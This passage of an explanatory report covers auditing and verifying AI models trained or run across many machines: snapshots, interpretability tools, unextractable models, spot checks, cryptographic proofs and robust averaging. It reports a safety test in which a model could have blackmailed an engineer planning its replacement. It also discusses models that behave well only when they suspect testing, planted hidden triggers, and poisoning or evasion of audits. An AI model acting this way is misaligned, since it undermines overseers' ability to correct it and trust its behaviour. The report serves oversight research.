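Shrinking the robot further would reduce its power quickly, because solar cells collect light in proportion to their area. A robot a tenth as long and wide would get about 0.75 nanowatts, while Lassiter and colleagues say that a well-designed processor made with their transistors can lose slightly less than 15 nanowatts through leakage alone. Current circuits use far more energy than fundamental physics requires. At room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a minimum known as Landauer's limit, so the current robot's 75 nanowatts could in principle power 25 trillion erasures a second.

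### The Kilobot swarm

Much larger robots had already shown that simple machines can coordinate in large numbers. Harvard SEAS's *A Self-Organizing Thousand-Robot Swarm* (2014) describes 1,024 Kilobots, each a few centimetres across, that arranged themselves into shapes such as a star and the letter K. An operator sent the command to all of them at once by infrared light.

After that, the robots relied on messages from their neighbours. They estimated distances from the strength of the infrared signal, which they could detect up to 10 centimetres away. Four "seed" robots coordinated the group. Akst reports in *Collective Robot Behavior* that a shape took up to 12 hours to form. The algorithm tolerated the errors and differences between robots that are common in large groups.

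*Programmable Self-assembly in a Thousand-Robot Swarm* (2014) presents its robots' self-assembly as the first fully autonomous collective behaviour in a swarm of a thousand robots. *Technical Problems With "Programmable self-assembly in a thousand-robot swarm"* (2017) objects that people had to place the seed robots by hand, so the swarm was only partly self-assembling. The objection is fair but limited, because the other robots found their places without individual directions.

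Each Kilobot has an 8-bit processor and a battery that stores about half a watt-hour. *Honeybee-like collective decision making in a kilobot swarm* (2023) states that a message can carry up to 9 bytes. *Hearing the shape of an arena with spectral swarm robotics* (2024) gives a maximum rate of 18 bytes a second between two robots, which drops to between 3 and 9 bytes a second in a dense group because messages collide. These rates are enough to share positions or simple votes. A newer design, the Pogobot, can exchange several kilobytes a second.

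### What a general AI would need

Molecules have learned a simple task, and microscopic robots have run short programs. Nobody has shown that a general AI could run on either.

A DNA network that links 100 pixels to two digits has 200 weights. The small language model in DiLoCo's main test had 150 million parameters, 750,000 times as many, and LLaMA-2 13B has 13 billion parameters, 65 million times as many.

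Putting more molecules in the same tube would not close this gap. If each of the 150 million weights needed a molecule with just 20 pairs of nucleotides, at the 2018 network's average concentration of 5 nanomolar, each litre would need almost 10 kilograms of DNA. Diluting the mixture a thousandfold would reduce this to about 10 grams, but the reactions would be a thousand times slower, so the amplifying step would take nearly two months instead of 83 minutes.

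The number of distinct sequences is also limited. To prevent unwanted reactions, Cherry used only three of the four nucleotides in most recognition sequences, and allowed no two sequences of 20 nucleotides to share a run of more than seven. This means no two can start with the same eight nucleotides, so at most 3⁸ = 6,561 sequences are possible. A network with n inputs and m outputs needs n + 3m sequences, which limits it to about 3.6 million weights. Longer sequences would raise this limit.

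Choosing between many outputs is also difficult, because every pair of outputs needs its own annihilator. *Lipid vesicle-based molecular robots* cites a DNA network that sorted patterns into 32 categories. For a language model with 30,000 possible tokens, Cherry's original method would need 450 million kinds of annihilator. Cherry suggests making the outputs compete for a shared resource instead, so the number of molecules would grow only in proportion to the number of outputs.

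Even if these problems were solved, the network would be slow. At one hour per layer, an 80-layer model would take more than three days to generate a token and 2.7 years to write a 300-token answer. If its circuits still worked only once, every token would also need a fresh set of molecules.

Microscopic robots would have enough energy to run the 150-million-parameter model, but they could not communicate enough. Each has 16 bytes of data memory, enough for eight 16-bit parameters, so storing the model's weights would take almost 19 million robots. Laid side by side, they would cover 1.3 square metres. Under the lighting that Lassiter and colleagues normally use for power, about 800 watts of light would fall on them, and their solar cells would produce about 1.4 watts of electricity. If each weight used 10 picojoules per token, the lower figure for the Pennsylvania transistor network, 1.4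 watts would be enough for over 900 tokens a second. This estimate leaves out the energy needed for communication and for storing intermediate results.

The robots could not reach that speed, because each would have to pass on its results after only eight multiplications and they can't send each other messages. Kilobots can send messages, but only very slowly. In the earlier example of an 80-layer model, each machine sends the next one 16 kilobytes per token. Even at their maximum rate, two Kilobots would need 15 minutes to transfer that much data, and the model would need several such transfers for every token.

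The system would also have to correct errors continually. If each robot lasted three months on average, a group of 19 million would lose one about every 0.4 seconds. The system would have to detect each failure and redirect the work to other robots with copies of the lost parameters. A DNA weight can lose individual molecules because it has billions of copies, but some reactions affect all the copies, such as leakage between strands that should not interact. Small errors would also build up from layer to layer. If each layer lost 1% of its signal, less than half would remain after 80 layers. The amplifying reaction in the 2018 network restores a weakened signal, but it brings every winning signal to the same level, so it would erase the differences in activation strength that a language model depends on.

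## Reading the state of a system that no one holds whole

An auditor who wants to know what a program is doing on one computer can pause the computer and copy its memory. A system spread over many machines has no single memory to copy, and there may be no one who can pause it. Part of its state is also in data travelling between machines. A busy link that carries 5 gigabits a second with a delay of 50 milliseconds has about 31 megabytes in transit at any moment. The auditor therefore has to collect readings from each part while the system keeps running, and readings taken at different moments may be inconsistent with each other.

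### Two nodes and one message

A learner in a SparseLoCo training run keeps a store of changes that it has not yet sent. Suppose the store holds 0.30 for one parameter, and the learner sends this amount to a server that adds up the changes it receives. The store drops to zero as soon as the learner sends the message. The first three rows of the table show what happens, and the last two show what an auditor can record by reading the two machines at different times.

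| | Learner's store | In transit | Server's total | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before sending | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| On the way | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| After arrival | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Auditor reads the learner before sending and the server after arrival | 0.30 | Not read | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Auditor reads the server before arrival and the learner after sending | 0 | Not read | 0 | 0 |

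The system was never in either of the auditor's two states. Restarting the run from the first would apply the change twice, and restarting it from the second would lose the change. *Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) uses an even simpler case, where two machines pass a single token back and forth. Badly timed readings show two tokens or none.

### The Chandy–Lamport algorithm

Chandy and Lamport's solution needs no common clock and lets the system keep running. Each node sends an extra message, called a marker, to separate what it sent before recording its state from what it sent afterwards.

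1. Any node can start. It records its own state and sends a marker on each outgoing link before it sends anything else.
2. A node that receives its first marker records its own state, notes that the link the marker came on was empty, and sends markers on all its outgoing links.
3. On each of its other incoming links, a node that has recorded its state lists the messages that arrive before the marker does. These are the messages that were in transit.
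4. Once a node has received a marker on every incoming link, it sends its records to whoever is collecting them.

Suppose the server starts a snapshot just after the learner sends its update of 0.30. The server records a total of 0 and sends the learner a marker. The learner records an empty store and sends a marker back. The update left before this marker, so it arrives first, and the server lists it as in transit. If the learner instead starts the snapshot before sending the update, it records 0.30 and sends its marker ahead of the update. The server records a total of 0 when the marker arrives. Both snapshots add up to 0.30.

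The recorded state may still be one that the system never passed through. Suppose node P records its state and sends a message, and then node Q sends a message before P's marker reaches it. The snapshot shows P before sending and Q after sending, although P sent first. Neither message depended on the other, so Q could have sent first, and the system would then have passed through the recorded state. Chandy and Lamport prove that the system could always have reached the recorded state from its state when the snapshot began, and could have continued from there to its state when the snapshot ended. A snapshot with this property is called consistent.

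Consistent snapshots can detect stable properties, which stay true once they become true. One that matters to regulators is whether a training run has passed a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a law places duties on the developer. The total can only rise, so if the snapshot shows that the run has passed the threshold, that is still true when the snapshot ends. If the snapshot shows a lower total, the auditor knows only that the run had not passed the threshold when the snapshot began. A dangerous capability is not a stable property, because later training can remove it or bring it back.

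The algorithm assumes that every link delivers every message in order and that every node follows the rules. Internet protocols resend lost data and restore its order, but if a volunteer switches off a computer halfway through, the markers due from it never arrive and the snapshot never finishes. A dishonest node is a worse problem, because it can pass on every marker correctly and still hand over false parameters without the algorithm revealing it.

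A company that owns all the machines can nearly meet these conditions. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a Google system that trains at several sites and saves its checkpoints with this algorithm. Each machine also counts its own steps, records the latest step count it has received for every other machine, and attaches these numbers to its messages. Google can use them to log the order of events in a run and replay the run exactly. Such a log would be more useful to an auditor than a single snapshot, because the auditor could study any past moment of training.

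### Which version is the model?

A consistent snapshot of a Decoupled DiLoCo run can contain a different version of the model for each learner, plus the synchroniser's version. Even a single version mixes parameters of different ages. In its experiments, Google divided the model into 24 fragments, and the synchroniser updated one at each step. When one fragment in a learner's version has just come from the synchroniser, another has had 23 steps of the learner's own training since its last update. A learner that returns after a breakdown may also be working from old parameters.

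An auditor who tests only the synchroniser's copy may miss what a learner's copy does. In the earlier DiLoCo example, two learners ended a round with a parameter at 0.8 and 0.6, and the average was 0.7. If some behaviour appears only when this parameter is above 0.75, the first learner's copy has it but the averaged copy does not. Averaging can also remove behaviour that all the copies share. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by two weights in turn. One learner's weights are 1 and 1 and the other's are −1 and −1, so both return the input unchanged. The averaged weights are 0 and 0, so the averaged network always returns zero.

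Real learners are unlikely to drift this far apart, because they keep returning to shared parameters. Testing the synchroniser's copy is therefore probably a good way to judge the learners' general ability, but a less reliable way to judge rare behaviours that depend on small differences.

An auditor who wants to know what the developer will release needs to test the synchroniser's copy at the end of training, while one who wants to know what a contributor could run today needs to test the copy on that contributor's machines. In a run like Covenant-72B, where every contributor held a full copy, testing the shared version would not establish what a contributor could run.

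### What interpretability tools need

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network is computing from the values inside it. Depending on the method, they need the parameters, the activations at chosen layers, or the ability to run the same input again.

One current method, the natural language autoencoder, needs all of these. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how they built it at Anthropic from two language models. The first, the verbaliser, receives the list of activations at one layer for one token and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the original list. If h is the original and ĥ the reconstruction, training reduces the squared distance between them:

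error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor can succeed only if the description contains information about the activations. After training, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the original activations. Nothing in the formula makes the descriptions readable, so the researchers first trained the verbaliser to summarise text, and it kept roughly that style afterwards.

The method can reveal things that a model doesn't write down. In one safety test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer who planned to replace it, but didn't. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the descriptions of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such descriptions appeared more often in tests than in ordinary use, and less often when they made the tests more realistic.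 This evidence is indirect, because they can't check the descriptions against what the model believed.

The descriptions also contain many false details. Their broad themes are more reliable, especially when they recur over several tokens. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims and used activations from several layers at once, but found that long training made the tool worse at some auditing tasks. Simpler tools can mislead too. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a survey of workshop papers, describes small classifiers that seemed to detect different kinds of reasoning inside a model but were responding to the format of the task.

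How much of what these tools need is on any one machine depends on how the model is divided.

| Division | Parameters on one node | Activations on one node |
|---|---|---|
| Complete copies | All, but perhaps not the same version as on other nodes | All, for the inputs that node handles |
| Between layers | Those of a few layers | Those of its own layers |
| Within layers | A slice of every layer | Complete values after each exchange, partial ones in between |
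| Between experts | Those of a few experts | Only for tokens that the network sends to those experts |

In the earlier example of an 80-layer model on ten machines, the seventh machine holds layers 49 to 56. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read activations about two-thirds of the way through a model, or around layer 53 here, so the seventh machine's owner could supply all the activations their method needs. But the verbaliser starts as a copy of the whole model and the reconstructor as a copy of its first 53 layers, so building the tool would require parameters from all ten machines. Bazzani and Mossing's version reads several layers, so it might also need activations from several owners.

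Dividing each layer among the machines makes activations easier to read. Each machine has the complete values after every exchange, so an auditor with access to just one machine could read the activations at every layer.

Repeating a run exactly is also harder on many machines. Anthropic's researchers tested a description of Claude's activations by editing it, turning the new text back into activations and inserting these into the model. Claude had been planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". When they changed the description to refer to a mouse, the rhyme changed to match about half the time. Such a test requires permission to alter values during a run, and an otherwise identical run for comparison. As Long points out, though, the same layer can give slightly different results on the same data, because rounding errors depend on the order in which machines add numbers. If two possible next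 tokens are almost equally likely, such a difference can change which one is chosen, and with it the rest of the text.

An auditor can avoid all these problems if the weights are public, by downloading the model and studying it in one place. Anyone with enough hardware could do this with BLOOM and Llama 2, which volunteers ran on Petals. A divided model is hardest to read when no complete copy exists outside the network.

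### Models designed to be unextractable

Long argues that some networks should ensure that no such copy ever exists. In these networks, contributors to a training run would receive credentials that entitle them to use the model or sell access to it. If a contributor could leave with all the weights, they could run the model in a data centre for less than the network charges. The credentials would then be worth little, and few people would pay for the computers needed to train the next model.

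Giving each contributor only a few layers does not protect the model enough, because a contributor can keep leaving and rejoining under new names until they have held every piece. Suppose a model has 20 stages, each copied on 50 of the network's 1,000 nodes, and an attacker controls two nodes. If the network assigns stages at random, the attacker will have held all 20 after each node has been reassigned about 36 times on average.

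*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prevent an attacker from combining pieces of a model copied at different times. The machines repeatedly change their pieces in ways that cancel out. Suppose the last weight on machine A is 2 and the first on machine B is 3, so together they multiply a signal by 6. The machines choose a random number, such as 5. A multiplies its weight by 5 and B divides its weight by 5, which gives 10 and 0.6, and the product is still 6. Next time they choose 0.5, and the weights become 5 and 1.2. An attacker who copied A's weight at the start and B's at the end has 2 and 1.2, which multiply to 2.4 instead of 6.

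Real models need a random matrix T and its inverse. If V is the table of weights that produces A's output and U the table that first receives it on B, the machines replace them with

V → VT

U → T⁻¹U

The two changes cancel because T × T⁻¹ leaves any signal unchanged. The machines then delete T. In tests on models with about half a billion and one billion parameters, Long and colleagues made 10,000 such changes with almost no effect on the output. Making one change every 30 seconds slowed the running model by about 3%.

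They also tried to rebuild a model from pieces that did not match. The assembled model predicted text no better than one with random weights. Repairing it by further training took at least 60% of the compute needed to train it from scratch. This is a strong deterrent, but it falls short of Long's original proposal, in which extracting a model would take more compute than training a new one. All the tests were simulations on a single machine, and the design assumes that most participants are honest.

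These changes would make an auditor's work much harder. Reading tools like Anthropic's learn what particular patterns of activations mean, but every change of T alters the patterns, so a tool trained on one set of activations would stop working 30 seconds later. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method prevents anyone from inspecting or disabling the weights, and that it could help people run harmful services "without fear of takedown or forensic analysis". They suggest that a varied group of participants should monitor the model's behaviour and publish the results.

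The protection works against a minority of participants but fails if all of them act together. The pieces always fit together at any one moment, so a consistent snapshot from every stage would contain a working model. If the stages were captured at different moments, the resulting model would be useless, whereas in most systems it would be only slightly wrong. A court could in principle order enough participants to provide a consistent snapshot, though it would first have to find them.

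An auditor could also reverse the changes with the network's help. If the same text passes through an unchanged model before and after several changes, the two sets of activations X and X′ are related by

X′ = XT̂

where T̂ combines all the changes in between. With enough text, the auditor can solve this equation for T̂ and convert new activations into the form that an existing tool can read. For a model with 2,048 activations per layer, this takes at least 2,048 tokens. Long and colleagues discuss the same calculation as a method of attack, and propose defences to stop anyone from arranging matching inputs. The network would have to make an exception for auditors.

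In response to worries about secrecy, Long points out that the training data, design and algorithms would all be public, which is more than the leading companies disclose. An auditor could then search the data for harmful material, for example. But the data, design and algorithms don't fully determine the model. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* compares two models with the same design and training data, one trained without hardware failures and one with simulated failures. After identical further training, the first scored 35.4 on a test of school mathematics and the second 28.7, although their programming scores were almost equal. Some of the gap may be chance, but it is a reason to test the model itself as well as examine how it was made.

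### Reading the settings of a material

An auditor may learn little from even a complete list of a physical neural network's settings. Dillavou and colleagues trained their 16-edge resistor network on a series of tasks and returned to one of them twice. The network learned that task all three times, but its resistances were different each time.

In the earlier two-resistor circuit, for example, 20 and 60 kilohms give the same output as 25 and 75, because only the ratio matters. An auditor who compared only the settings would wrongly conclude that two such circuits do different things. An auditor could also wrongly conclude that two networks with the same settings do the same thing. Any junction in the 16-edge network can serve as an input or an output, so the same resistances can carry out different tasks depending on where the user connects the wires. An auditor therefore needs to know the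 wiring and the choice of inputs and outputs as well as the settings.

The settings also move while the network's function stays the same. Noise and component faults cause some of this drift, as described earlier, and the designers of the resistor network added a deliberate upward drift in resistance to save power. For the transistor network, Dillavou and colleagues describe the motion near a solution G* as

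rate of change of G = −M(G − G*) + B

where G stands for the settings, B for the push from the faults, and M for how strongly learning corrects an error in each direction. Some combinations of changes don't affect the output, so learning doesn't correct them and only B acts. The researchers compare the resulting drift to the way firing patterns in the brain change while behaviour stays the same. Nobody can predict the direction of the drift in advance, because the faults differ from one device to the next. A change in the settings is therefore poor evidence that the network has begun to do something new.

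Measuring a setting can change it. The capacitors that hold the transistor network's gate voltages are typically 2.2 microfarads, and an ordinary voltmeter with a resistance of 10 megohms would drain about 4% of the voltage in a second. A better instrument would drain less, but the much smaller capacitors on a chip would lose their charge far faster.

A second device with settings copied from the first would behave slightly differently. Dillavou and colleagues built two networks to be identical, and their voltages still differed by about 1 millivolt, or 1% of a typical voltage drop. A difference like this could change the device's answer when an input is near the boundary between two answers.

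DNA networks are easier to copy than to read. Current ones work only once, so each test uses up the sample being tested. But every drop of a well-mixed solution has the same concentrations, so an auditor could divide a trained mixture into ten small tubes and use one for each test.

### Testing behaviour instead

An auditor who can't read a system's state can still give it inputs and examine its outputs. This works for servers, resistors and DNA, and the auditor doesn't need to know where the parts are or who owns them.

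For some physical networks, testing a few inputs can reveal everything the system does. A network of ordinary resistors is linear, so the effects of its inputs add up. If it has three inputs, an auditor can apply 1 volt to each in turn, with the others at zero, and use the measured outputs to calculate the output for any other combination of voltages to within measurement error. A network of transistors is not linear, so its response to one input may be little help in predicting its response to another.

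A language model has too many possible inputs to test them all. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are 900 million possible two-token sequences. If one of them triggers a hidden behaviour, a million tests of one random sequence each have only about a 0.1% chance of including it. Tests can therefore provide strong evidence of harmful behaviour when they find it, but little evidence that a model has no rare triggers.

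Still, reading a model's internals often adds less than expected. *Pando* (2026) describes a test in which an AI agent saw ten questions and a model's answers, then had to predict the model's decisions in new cases. When the model explained its decisions truthfully, the questions and answers alone were at least as useful as any method that also read its internals. Reading the internals helped only when it isolated the features that the decisions depended on.

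*How to train your model organism* (2026) describes similar experiments on models with planted biases. An auditing agent that could only exchange messages with these models found the bias more often in those whose outputs mentioned it more often (correlation 0.79). Informative internal readings did not always help the agent find the bias.

Together, the two studies suggest that internal access helps an auditor little when a model is open about its reasons. It helps much more when the model conceals them, provided the auditor has a tool that can find them. In the blackmail test, Claude's reply and written reasoning gave no sign that it might have suspected a test. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could pass every examination limited to its replies and written reasoning.

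An open network could help with this problem, because an auditor can join as an ordinary user and send requests that look like everyone else's. But different requests may reach different machines, which may hold different versions of the model, so a good answer from one route doesn't show that another route would give the same one.

Test results also go out of date while training continues. *From Interpretability to Control* mentions a 2026 proof that a fixed set of tests on a model's outputs can't guarantee that the model will stay aligned (keep behaving as intended) after an update. The contributors to Covenant-72B updated their model about every 21 minutes, so a set of tests that took a day to run on the live model would mix results from about 68 versions. To test just one version, the auditor would need a saved copy, and in an unextractable network the participants would have to preserve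 and run that copy together.

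## Checking work done on machines one does not control

In a shared training run, a volunteer's machine returns a file of numbers that should be an update to the model. A volunteer who skipped the computation could send random numbers or a copy of someone else's file, and nobody could tell by looking at it. The same problem arises when a model is used to answer questions rather than being trained. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, point out that a provider may quietly serve a smaller model than it advertises. The recipient has to decide whether a result came from the agreed model, data and procedure, usually without the resources to repeat all the work.

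### Recomputing a sample

The cheapest check is to redo a few contributions chosen at random. If 5% of contributions are false, the chance that n checks find at least one of them is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If 5% of contributions are bad, ten random checks have a 40% chance of finding at least one, 59 have a 95% chance and 90 have a 99% chance, however large the training run is. The Covenant-72B run, for example, received roughly 90,000 contributions, if each covered the standard 11.8 million tokens. Recomputing 90 of them would take one contributor's machine about 30 hours and use about a thousandth of the computing that the whole run required.

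Random checks can find widespread cheating but are likely to miss rare cheating. If one of 90,000 contributions is false, checking 90 of them at random has a 0.1% chance of including it. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) warns that some attacks can damage a training run within a few steps, before a random check is likely to reach them.

Nodes also mustn't know in advance what the checkers will recompute. In *VeriLLM* (2025), a node first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from all its intermediate values. If the node later changed any value, the code would no longer match. A random draw then picks which positions in the text to recompute. Any verifier can compare its own results with the committed values, so one honest verifier is enough to expose a false answer.

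### Why honest machines disagree

Two machines that do the same computation correctly often get slightly different numbers, because rounding errors depend on the order of addition. A 16-bit format common in AI, bf16, keeps only eight significant binary digits of each number, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. If a machine rounds after every step, adding 256 + 1 + 1 from left to right gives 256, because rounding removes each 1, but adding the two 1s first gives 258.

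A large model adds up thousands of terms at a time. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) explain in *TOPLOC* that the sum can vary with the type of graphics card, the software version and the number of processors that share a layer.

Honest machines can produce slightly different results, so a checker has to accept results that are close enough, which could also let some cheating pass. Comparing commitments from two machines doesn't work, because a difference of one digit in the results produces a completely different commitment. Physical neural networks would need an even wider tolerance, because no two devices behave exactly alike.

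### Deposits

Sampling deters cheats only if they lose something when a check catches them. Long describes schemes in which contributors put down a deposit, or stake, before taking part and forfeit it if a check finds a false gradient.

Suppose an honest contribution costs $10 to compute and earns $12, for a profit of $2. A cheat who computes nothing keeps the whole $12 if nobody checks, but loses the deposit D if somebody does. If checkers recompute 5% of contributions, the cheat's average profit is

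0.95 × 12 − 0.05 × D

This is less than $2 only if the deposit is more than $188. If they recompute only 1%, the deposit has to be more than $988. Fewer checks therefore require larger deposits, and Long lists the need for contributors to have spare money as well as computers as a disadvantage. Deposits also do little to deter someone who wants to sabotage the model and is willing to lose $188 to do it.

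### Fingerprints of activations

TOPLOC, from Prime Intellect, reduces the data needed to check a model's answers. While the model writes, the node takes the last layer's activations once every 32 tokens and records the 128 largest, with their positions. Ong and colleagues chose the largest because rounding mostly disturbs small values. The node encodes them in the coefficients of a polynomial, from which a checker can recover the value at each position. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, this fingerprint takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for all of the last layer's activations.

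The checker needs a copy of the model. It runs the prompt and the finished answer through the model in one pass, which is much faster than generating the answer token by token. Computers store each activation as a few digits and a power of two. The checker rejects the answer if the power of two differs for more than 38 of the 128 activations compared, or if the digits differ too much.

When nodes ran the agreed model and prompt on different graphics cards and software, at most 28 of the 128 values differed. At least 67 differed when a node secretly changed the prompt, and at least 125 when it used another model. TOPLOC made no mistakes in these tests. But Ong and colleagues chose its limits after measuring the differences caused by hardware and software, so the tests don't show how often it would wrongly reject correct results from chips or programs they hadn't tried.

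A valid fingerprint also shows only that someone ran the right model over the text, which a cheaper model could have written. Ong and colleagues add that slight changes from further training are hard to detect. This matters for safety because a small change in the parameters can still change how a model behaves.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a related method, in which the node commits to all its activations and then reveals only a few of them. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter model, whereas a full cryptographic proof took 388 seconds. The method is faster because it gives a weaker guarantee, which relies on the assumption that activations from different models are easy to tell apart.

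### Replaying a training run

Proof-of-learning applies spot checks to training. The trainer saves the model at intervals and records the data used in between. A checker starts from one saved state, repeats the training steps that followed and sees whether the result is close to the next saved state. For a model the size of Covenant-72B, each saved state takes up about a terabyte.

Rounding differences build up over many steps, so the checker has to allow a wide margin. Long cites a 2023 paper, *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, whose authors include the method's inventors. The paper showed that a dishonest trainer can forge records that pass the check. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) object that exact replay doesn't allow for contributors who improve on their instructions, for instance by training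 on extra data.

Another option is to give the same work to two nodes and call in a referee if their results differ. The referee can find the first step where they disagree by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million steps, and then recompute only that step. Xia and colleagues note that one honest provider among several is enough for this to work. But the network does all the work at least twice, and honest machines have to add numbers in the same order for their results to match exactly.

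### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner can't alter, and sign a statement of which program ran there. The recipient checks the signature instead of the numbers, so rounding doesn't matter. Xia and colleagues describe this method as fast, but it requires trust in the chip's maker and in the design of the protected area. The machine's owner also has unlimited time alone with the chip, and anyone who extracted its signing key could sign false statements. A network that required such chips would have to turn away volunteers whose machines lack them.

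### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof can show that an answer follows from a committed set of parameters and a given input. Anyone can check the proof without repeating the work or trusting a chip maker. Most provers for large language models use a method called sumcheck, which suits neural networks because their computations consist mainly of long sums.

For example, suppose a node returns 10 as the sum of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The formula f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y gives these four numbers when x and y are each 0 or 1.

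1. The node adds f(x, 0) and f(x, 1) and sends the result, 3 + 4x. The checker tries x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 3 and 7, which add up to 10.
2. The checker picks a random x, such as 5, for which 3 + 4x is 23. The node sends f(5, y) = 11 + y. The checker tries y = 0 and y = 1 and gets 11 and 12, which add up to 23.
3. The checker picks a random y, such as 7, and calculates f(5, 7) = 18. This matches 11 + 7, so the checker accepts the claim.

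A node that claimed a total of 11 would have to send a false formula in step 1, such as 3 + 5x. This equals the true formula only at x = 0, so the checker's random x would almost certainly leave the node with another false claim, and the last calculation would expose the error. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion numbers needs only about 30 rounds.

Checking a proof takes little computation, but producing one takes a lot, because the proof has to cover every intermediate value in a kind of arithmetic that AI chips handle slowly. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a system meant to show users that a reply came from the model a company claims to be running. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times the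 ordinary computation. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a competing system and compares the two. The table also includes Xia and colleagues' measurements of VeriLoRA, a system for proving fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

| System | Size of model | What one proof covers | Time, compared with the computation itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriLoRA | 3 to 13 billion parameters | One fine-tuning step that changes only a small add-on | About 1,000 times |
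| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | By default, one token | 70 to 95 times |
| Sable | 32 billion | A whole reply | 41 to 50 times |

Sable's proof for a request of 4,096 tokens costs about 6 cents, which some users might pay for an important answer. But the proof covers a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, so every rounding step has one correct result. On a standard test text, this version's most likely next token matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions. Solberg warns that Sable's proofs, unlike FlashProve's, would gradually leak secret parameters, so Sable suits models whose parameters are already public.

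Proving a whole training run still takes far too much compute. At VeriLoRA's overhead, proving every step of Covenant-72B's training would take about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the compute used to train Grok 4. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) instead proves only that the finished model reaches a claimed score at predicting text chosen by an auditor. For a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, this took 131 seconds. The proof doesn't show what data or procedure produced the model.

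### How Gauntlet scored contributions

Covenant-72B used a scoring system called Gauntlet, which measures whether a contribution improves the model instead of checking how the contributor made it. Contributors can therefore use different hardware and methods. Lidin and colleagues first used Gauntlet in 2025 to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters.

In each round, a validator tests some of the updates on a small random sample of text. Each update's score is

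score = loss before the update − loss after it

If the loss falls from 2.700 to 2.680, the score is 0.020. An update that makes the model worse gets a negative score.

A contributor who copied someone else's useful update would also score well. To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns each contributor particular data to train on, and the validator measures the improvement on that data too. An honest update usually helps more with the text it came from, perhaps by 0.025 instead of 0.020. Gauntlet records +1 when the assigned data shows the larger improvement and −1 otherwise, and keeps a running average μ:

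μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) × (+1 or −1)

The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly past results fade. An honest contributor's μ drifts towards +1. A copier's comparison is about equally likely to go either way, so its μ stays near 0.

Scores vary a lot from round to round, and in the 2025 run the validators could test only five contributors per round. Gauntlet therefore ranks the contributors tested together and uses the results to update a long-term rating for each, as chess ratings do. The final score is this rating multiplied by μ, so a copier gets almost nothing however useful the copied updates are. Payments in 2025 rose with the square of the gap between a contributor's score and the lowest score, which encouraged people to enter one strong machine instead of several weak ones.

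The validator also runs quicker tests on more contributors. It checks that updates arrive on time and in the right format, and compares a few parameters from each contributor's copy with its own. A contributor fails if its copy is more than about three updates out of step. Each failure cuts μ by a quarter.

Gauntlet also limits the size of updates, because a single very large one could ruin the model before its sender's score fell. For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues scaled updates relative to the median size, so an update 50 times larger than the rest would not count 50 times as much. On average, 24.4 contributors submitted updates in each round, about seven more than the run used. Some updates were left out because of the limit of 20 per round, not because they had failed a test.

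In the 2025 simulations, Gauntlet gave higher ratings to a contributor who trained on twice as much data and lower ratings to one who fell behind. No contributor tried to harm the model, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious behaviour may go undetected. Gauntlet also needs all the copies to stay synchronised, because differences between them made the scores hard to interpret. It would therefore be difficult to combine with Decoupled DiLoCo or gossip, which let copies differ.

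The validator is another weak point. Several validators can combine their scores, but in 2025 the one with the largest deposit supplied the official copy of the model and the list of accepted contributors.

### Averages that tolerate bad nodes

A Byzantine fault is a failure in which a node sends wrong or deliberately misleading results instead of stopping. Averaging the nodes' results does not protect against it. Suppose five nodes propose changes to one parameter of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and −100. The mean is −19.2, so one bad node reverses the direction of the update. The median, or middle value, is still 1.0.

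Byzantine-robust methods apply this idea to millions of parameters at once. Some discard updates that are far from the rest, and some limit how far any update can shift the average. If each value must stay within 0.5 of a previous estimate of 1.0, the −100 becomes 0.5 and the mean is 0.9.

The median fails once at least half the values are bad, and guarantees for real training are often much weaker. Long cites a proof that training without a central server still works if up to 9.09% of nodes are malicious. In a network of 20 nodes, that allows for one malicious node. In an open network, one person can register several nodes, so malicious people can exceed the limit even if they are a smaller share of the participants. Attackers can also send values that stay close to the honest ones, and Long notes that such attacks have made models useless even when the training met its mathematical guarantee.

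Most of these guarantees assume that every node computes an update for the whole model. If the model's layers are split among nodes, each node sends activations that the next node uses immediately, so there is no average to remove outliers from. Nodes with copies of the same layers process different text, so their outputs differ even when they all follow the protocol.

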